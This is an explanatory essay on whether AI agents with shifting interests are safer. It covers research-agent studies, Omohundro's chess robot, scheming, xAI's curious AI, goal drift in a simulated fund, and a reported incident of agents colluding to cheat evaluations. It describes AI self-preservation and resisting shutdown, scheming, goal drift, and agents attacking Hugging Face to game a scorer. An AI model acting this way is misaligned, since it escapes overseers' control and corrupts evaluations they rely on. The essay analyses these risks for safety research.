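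One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in a program called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate budget for computing.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

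The agent ran into trouble when its first ideas failed. In the personas project, it had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on one method after five hours. In the tables project, it rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. One of the original authors objected that a few failed attempts can't establish that.

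Both agents could have started again, because they had used less than half of their budgets for model calls. Copies of the model repeatedly reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the authors later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the authors who reviewed the work, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

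These agents dropped aims during the inquiry, as a problem-driven researcher would, but they didn't use a failure to find a better problem. If six signals all fail to reveal unusual data, a researcher might ask what the signals have in common, or whether the artificial data was hiding the effect. The agents treated the failures as answers to the original question. Unlike the art students with the most original drawings, they stopped exploring early, even when their instructions told them to continue.

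Kirgis and colleagues list several causes, including poor judgement about what counts as good research, uncreative responses to setbacks, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of resources, and a tendency to forget instructions. They disagree with one another about whether the deeper problem is the agents' lack of creativity or their failure to revise their first beliefs. They acknowledge that the set-up may also have contributed. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which makes a paper about a negative result more attractive.

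In a repeat of the tables project, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software Codex, used up the $3,000 in just over two days, so it didn't repeat the mistake of leaving money unspent. It also found a real dataset of the right kind, where the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data. But it still ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

Two questions are too few to show how well agents do research in general, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders, as they disclose, are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The logs are therefore more informative than the scores, because they record when the agents stopped exploring and how much of their budgets remained. They are good evidence of what these agents did, but weaker evidence that different instructions wouldn't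 have helped.

### Who sets the priorities

AI companies already use agents heavily in their own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams have stopped holding office hours for colleagues' technical problems because agents now do much of that work.

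In its September 2026 statement *Research acceleration*, OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". People there also choose which findings to follow up and when to scale up, pause or release a system. This matches the distinction Amayuelas and colleagues draw between answering given questions and coming up with good ones. It also fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had the skills to run experiments but chose the wrong ones.

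However, the statement describes who makes the decisions at OpenAI, not what its agents are capable of. A company might leave these decisions to people because its agents have poor judgement, or because it wants to stay in control even if their judgement is good. An agent could also influence the priorities by choosing which unexpected results to report to the people who set them.

We could test whether agents can choose good research questions by starting the experiment of Kirgis and colleagues one step earlier. We would give an agent the literature in a field, ask it what to work on, and mix its proposals with questions that researchers in the field had chosen for themselves. Experts could then rank the questions without knowing who had proposed them. We would learn which questions look promising now, but it might take years of work on them to learn which had been worth asking.

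## Are agents with shifting interests safer?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of this work concerns agents with goals, because a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it against everyone's wishes. If the danger comes from holding on to one goal, an agent that moves from problem to problem might be safer, since it could lose interest in a plan before doing much harm. But it might also be more dangerous, because nobody could check in advance which problem it would take up next.

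### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential argument that goals are dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that only wants to play chess. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

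1. The robot chooses the actions that it expects to lead to the most good chess.
2. It can't play chess once somebody has switched it off, so it will try to stay on.
3. More computing power would help it play better, so it will try to get more, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts.
4. Better algorithms would improve all its later games, so it will try to improve itself, and will treat any barrier in its way as another problem to solve.
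5. If its goal changed, it would play less chess, so it will try to keep its goal as it is.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to the last step. A robot might want to change its goal if the goal was about what goal it had. To save memory, it might delete parts of a long goal that it never expected to use. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and let its enemies know, to deter them.

### Present goals and lasting goals

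Omohundro's argument doesn't require the robot's goal to be permanent. Omohundro starts from the robot's current goal and concludes that the robot will try to keep it. But the argument works only if that goal concerns the future. A robot that cared only about its next move might still take over another computer to help it choose that move, but it would have no reason to make sure it still had the same goal next year.

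The robot has a reason to stay switched on or improve itself only if it also expects to keep pursuing chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) relies on this when it explains that a system that has copied itself will usually still want to survive because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of its copies' commitment. A robot with shifting interests can't be as certain of its own commitment.

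Suppose the robot has a 10% chance each day of permanently losing interest in chess. It can then expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 days of chess, counting today, even if it could run for a century, so it has much less reason to resist somebody who wants to switch it off next month. But if it could make its interest in chess permanent, it would get a century of chess instead of ten days. Among robots that care about future chess, those with the least stable interests would gain the most by making them permanent.

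| What the agent might do | What gives it a reason | Effect of expecting its interests to shift |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | A goal about the future that it expects to keep | Weaker reason |
| Improve itself | A goal about the future that it expects to keep | Weaker reason |
| Gain resources | Any present goal that the resources would serve | Weaker reason to save for its present goal |
| Protect its goal | A present goal about the future | Stronger reason, if it can stop the shift |

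The table describes an agent that cares only about its present interest. If the agent also wants to satisfy whatever interests it has later, it has a reason to collect resources that are useful for almost any goal, such as money and computing power. A student who doesn't yet know what she will study has a similar reason to save money.

The curious agents that researchers have built have shifting interests but a fixed rule for choosing them. A robot that practises whatever it is improving at has no reason to protect its interest in pushing balls. But if it could plan far enough ahead, it would have a reason to protect the rule, avoid being switched off and get better sensors, because each would help it learn more. The argument therefore applies to its drive to learn much as it applies to the other robot's goal of playing chess.

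### Abandoning a goal

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent is irrational in the relevant sense only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. When the robot gives up chess, it no longer has that goal, so it hasn't made this mistake.

One objection in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that an AI may judge all future states by the values it has now. Suppose the robot can play ten games a day for 100 days, and is considering a permanent switch to draughts. It could score its future in either of two ways:

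Σ V_0(s_t) or Σ V_t(s_t),

where s_t is the state of the world on day t, V_0 is the robot's values today, and V_t is its values on day t. If each game it values is worth 1, staying with chess earns 1,000 on either formula. Switching to draughts earns 0 on the formula with V_0, but still earns 1,000 on the formula with V_t.

Southan and colleagues seem right that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to use V_0. But developers have good reasons to build agents that use it. An agent that used V_t could get a perfect score by adopting the goal of letting the days pass, so it would be useless for long projects.

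Another gap in the argument is that agents usually have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that staying on may serve one goal without serving all of them together. If the robot assigns a value of 1,000 to chess and −5,000 to disobeying its owner, it will let her switch it off. We therefore can't predict resistance to shutdown without assumptions about an agent's goals and how much each one matters to it.

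*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about keeping options open. It reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also found that superintelligent agents may tend to do this. It objects that people like to keep their options open too, and that an agent with this tendency wouldn't necessarily care about it enough to cause a catastrophe. Agents with changing interests may value open options more than most. The objection doesn't show that they would be safe, but it does show that the argument that they are dangerous needs an estimate of how strong the tendency would be.

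### Whether AI needs goals of its own

Rohin Shah agrees that an AI with even slightly wrong goals could be dangerous, but not that a very intelligent AI must have goals. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he suggests that we tend to describe a system as pursuing a goal when we have no better way to predict it. If that is our only reason, we should be much less confident in using the description to predict extreme behaviour, such as seizing power. He thinks an intelligent agent could in principle exist without accumulating power.

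Shah still expects people to build goal-directed AI by default, because people naturally state what they want as a goal. But the goal could belong to the person and the AI together. For example, a person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only until the evening. He doesn't claim that this is safe, since a powerful planner could do a lot of damage in a day.

He also considers an assistant that helps its user with whatever she wants. If she loses interest in chess and takes up draughts, the assistant does too, so it has no reason of its own to protect the goal of playing chess. Shah once said that such an agent was not goal-directed. He no longer describes it that way, but still thinks the difference from an agent with its own goals is important. The assistant's aims change because its user's do, which should make it easier to control than an agent that follows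 its own curiosity.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI able to complete long and difficult tasks will behave as though it wants things. Any long plan runs into obstacles. An agent that switched to pursuing something new at each one would rarely finish, so a successful agent must keep finding new ways to reach the same result. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the agent.

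Suppose a task has 20 obstacles. If each one has a 10% chance of permanently diverting an agent, the agent will finish 12% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, it will finish 82% of the time. Developers who train agents to finish long tasks will therefore tend to get agents that are hard to divert.

Soares adds that an agent may persistently pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but people wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends, and they later invented birth control. If an agent's target differs from its developers', their attempt to switch the agent off is one more obstacle to reaching its target.

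This argument is strong for tasks with a specified result, such as repairing a complex program, but weaker for research in which nobody knows what result to aim for. Novelty search did well in the hard maze but usually failed once the robots could leave it. Wandering may therefore be useful for discovering something, but it is a poor way to reach a chosen place in a large world.

Persistence also doesn't have to outlast the task. Our ecologist overcame two years of obstacles to understand the oxygen in her lake, and might then have moved to another subject. An AI could be equally persistent for 16 hours and then have no further aims. But during those 16 hours, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

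### Clean and messy goals

The arguments of Omohundro and Soares are easiest to picture for an agent whose goal is separate from its other abilities. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. The agent has something like a slot for its goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. If we replaced "chess" with "draughts" in the slot, the same engine would play draughts.

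In messy goal-directedness, behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal comes from a mix of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. A man may not want a cookie until he walks past the jar. A bond trader may rely on rules of thumb that work better than reasoning about every trade but would fail if he started trading cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AIs to be partly messy, because rules of thumb save time in familiar situations. The language model that sometimes fetched a useless key on its way through a maze may be an example.

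Carlsmith's report is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. He imagines two people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, whereas Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals. If an AI's values affect its abilities in this way, an AI with a hidden goal may also do worse at its job than one that likes the work. Scheming may also require a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does, because the AI has to base its good behaviour on a calculation about power.

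Messiness isn't enough to make an agent safe. As Carlsmith points out, people are messy and still seek power. A messy agent also needn't be curious, since its aims may change only because its surroundings have. Still, Carlsmith thinks one of the main ways the discussion of alignment could be substantially misguided is by picturing AIs as too much like utility maximisers.

### A maximally curious AI

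When Elon Musk launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as a safety measure. TechCentral reported that xAI would try to build a "maximally curious" AI instead of explicitly programming morality into it. Musk argued that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

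A curious AI would have some reason to keep people alive, because they keep producing new books, machines and disputes, and it could learn a great deal from them. But how it treated them would depend on how its designers defined curiosity. *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces xAI's summary of the launch, which describes the aim as minimising the error between what the AI thinks is true and what is actually true.

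| What the designers reward | How the AI might treat people |
|---|---|
| Having few errors in its predictions | Make them more predictable, or do without them |
| Being surprised | Watch them until it finds something more random |
| Getting better at predicting | Study them until it stops improving, then turn to something else |

An agent that wants to make few prediction errors could unplug a screen that shows random coin tosses, because it can't predict them. People are also hard to predict, so it could remove them for the same reason. xAI could reply that it wants the AI to know as many truths as possible, not just avoid mistakes, and that removing people would remove many truths worth knowing. The designers would then have to turn this aim into a training objective.

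Even if the AI stayed interested in people, it might not treat them well. The psychologists who used outcome devaluation were curious about rats, and they gave them injections that made them ill. An experimenter can often learn more by interfering with something than by leaving it alone, and may need only a few specimens. Curiosity could still be useful alongside other motives. For example, an assistant that wanted to know what its user meant might ask before doing something irreversible.

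Maximal curiosity is also a fixed goal. The AI might study people this year and stars the next, but Omohundro's argument implies that it would have the same reasons as the chess robot to stay switched on and gather resources. If the AI finds people interesting, it has a reason to keep them around, but not to let them keep the energy and computers it could use for its research.

### Steering an open-ended search

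Designers who don't want to fix a goal might instead set up an open-ended search, a process that keeps producing new agents and ideas. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why such a process is hard to control. They distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward usually expresses the designer's hope directly, whereas in open-ended search it is often only a guess about what will lead to good results.

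Ecoffet and colleagues imagine that somebody had hoped evolution would produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it produced people who feel hunger and desire, use birth control, and sometimes question their own desires. Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what we value, including justice and deep intellectual work, exists because people stopped pursuing only survival and reproduction. Much alignment research aims to prevent AI systems from departing from their objective as people did from evolution's. But an AI that had to make as many paperclips as possible would be harmful partly because it could never decide that paperclips were trivial.

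An agent that can reject a bad objective can also reject a good one. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but can't choose the products. Past attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing to solve the problem they were brought in for. People may therefore be able to shape what a search has produced even when they can't predict the search.

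They suggest measuring this unpredictability by copying a search partway through, running the copies with different random numbers, and seeing how far apart they end up. They also suggest using novelty search to find as many new ways of driving as possible without ever testing a robot that hits a wall. This is difficult because the program would have to recognise a dangerous robot before trying it. They offer few confident recommendations and say that much of the existing evidence is inconclusive.

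*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance that worked early on may stop working as a system changes. For example, a rule against hitting walls is little help once the system has moved from driving through mazes to designing them. People would have to keep updating the rules, and they might not know a rule had failed until something went wrong.

We know what a chess robot is trying to do. An agent with shifting interests can still be predictable if we know the rule it follows, such as practising whatever it is improving at. But to check that this rule is safe, we would have to know everything the agent might one day be able to learn, including things we haven't thought of.

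### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Language-model agents can also depart from their goals even when nobody designed them to. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's prompt set the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news of more profitable rivals, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. No message contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

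The drift score compares this run with one in which the agent had no such pressure:

drift = (share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure) − (the same share with pressure).

If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. Arike and colleagues counted negative scores as zero and averaged the results over 20 pairs of runs.

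When the prompt simply stated the goal of reducing emissions, the models' drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When the goal was profit and the messages favoured low emissions, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift may have been higher with the profit goal because the models preferred low emissions, or because the messages favouring low emissions were more persuasive. Telling an agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals.

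In another experiment, the agent first had to make money so that it could reduce emissions later. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent was supposed to return to reducing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it kept slightly too many of the old stocks. The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong things.

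Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit-making phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of those replies. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

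If they are right, the drifting agents are more like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted than a researcher who has found a better problem. Such drift could also be dangerous in the way Omohundro feared. An agent that starts by making money for some other purpose may end up pursuing money for its own sake. Arike and colleagues call this intrinsification and designed the profit-first experiment to detect early signs of it.

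The four models are now several generations old, and all the tests used one simulated fund. Arike and colleagues advise against using this test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Drift and revision

An agent should sometimes change its aims. If the fund's agent discovered that a company had faked its emissions figures, we would want it to stop buying that company's stock. If it learned that reducing the portfolio's emissions only moved the same pollution to other companies, it might have a good reason to question the goal itself. A justified revision responds to a reason that bears on the aim, whereas drift is caused by something else, such as how often the agent has done the same thing before.

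We could distinguish goal revision from goal drift by changing when the agent gets the reason for a new goal. An argument that justifies the new goal in the fortieth quarter should also justify it in the first, so an agent that accepts the argument only after a long run of profitable trades is probably drifting. We could also take the reason away, for example by revealing that the email that persuaded the agent to pursue profit was forged. An agent that had revised its goal should then go back to reducing emissions, while one that had drifted might keep pursuing profit.

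The agents that kept their high-emission stocks after the profit phase had clearly drifted, because they had been instructed when to return to the original goal and had learned nothing that gave them a reason not to. The experiments with pressure are harder to judge, because a fund's stakeholders may have a legitimate say in its goals and the messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest. One email included the argument that higher profits would help pension funds. An agent that changed its investments after reading it could have given a reason, but even a good reason might not give it the authority to act without asking.

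David Deutsch thinks a general intelligence must be able to revise any of its aims. An agent that could do this might reason its way into either dropping a harmful goal or adopting one. It would be safer if it explained its reasons to the people responsible for the goal before acting on those reasons. But then it would need at least one steady aim, to keep consulting those people.

### Understanding the scorer

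In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* says that METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

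This fits both descriptions of behaviour. The agents had found something they didn't understand and tried to learn how it worked, as a curious researcher would, but understanding a scorer also helps an agent get a higher score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

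In a safe simulation, we could give similar agents full marks without explaining the scorer. Agents that only wanted the marks should stop, while curious ones should keep investigating. If we instead explained the scorer completely but withheld the marks, the curious agents should lose interest and the others should keep trying.
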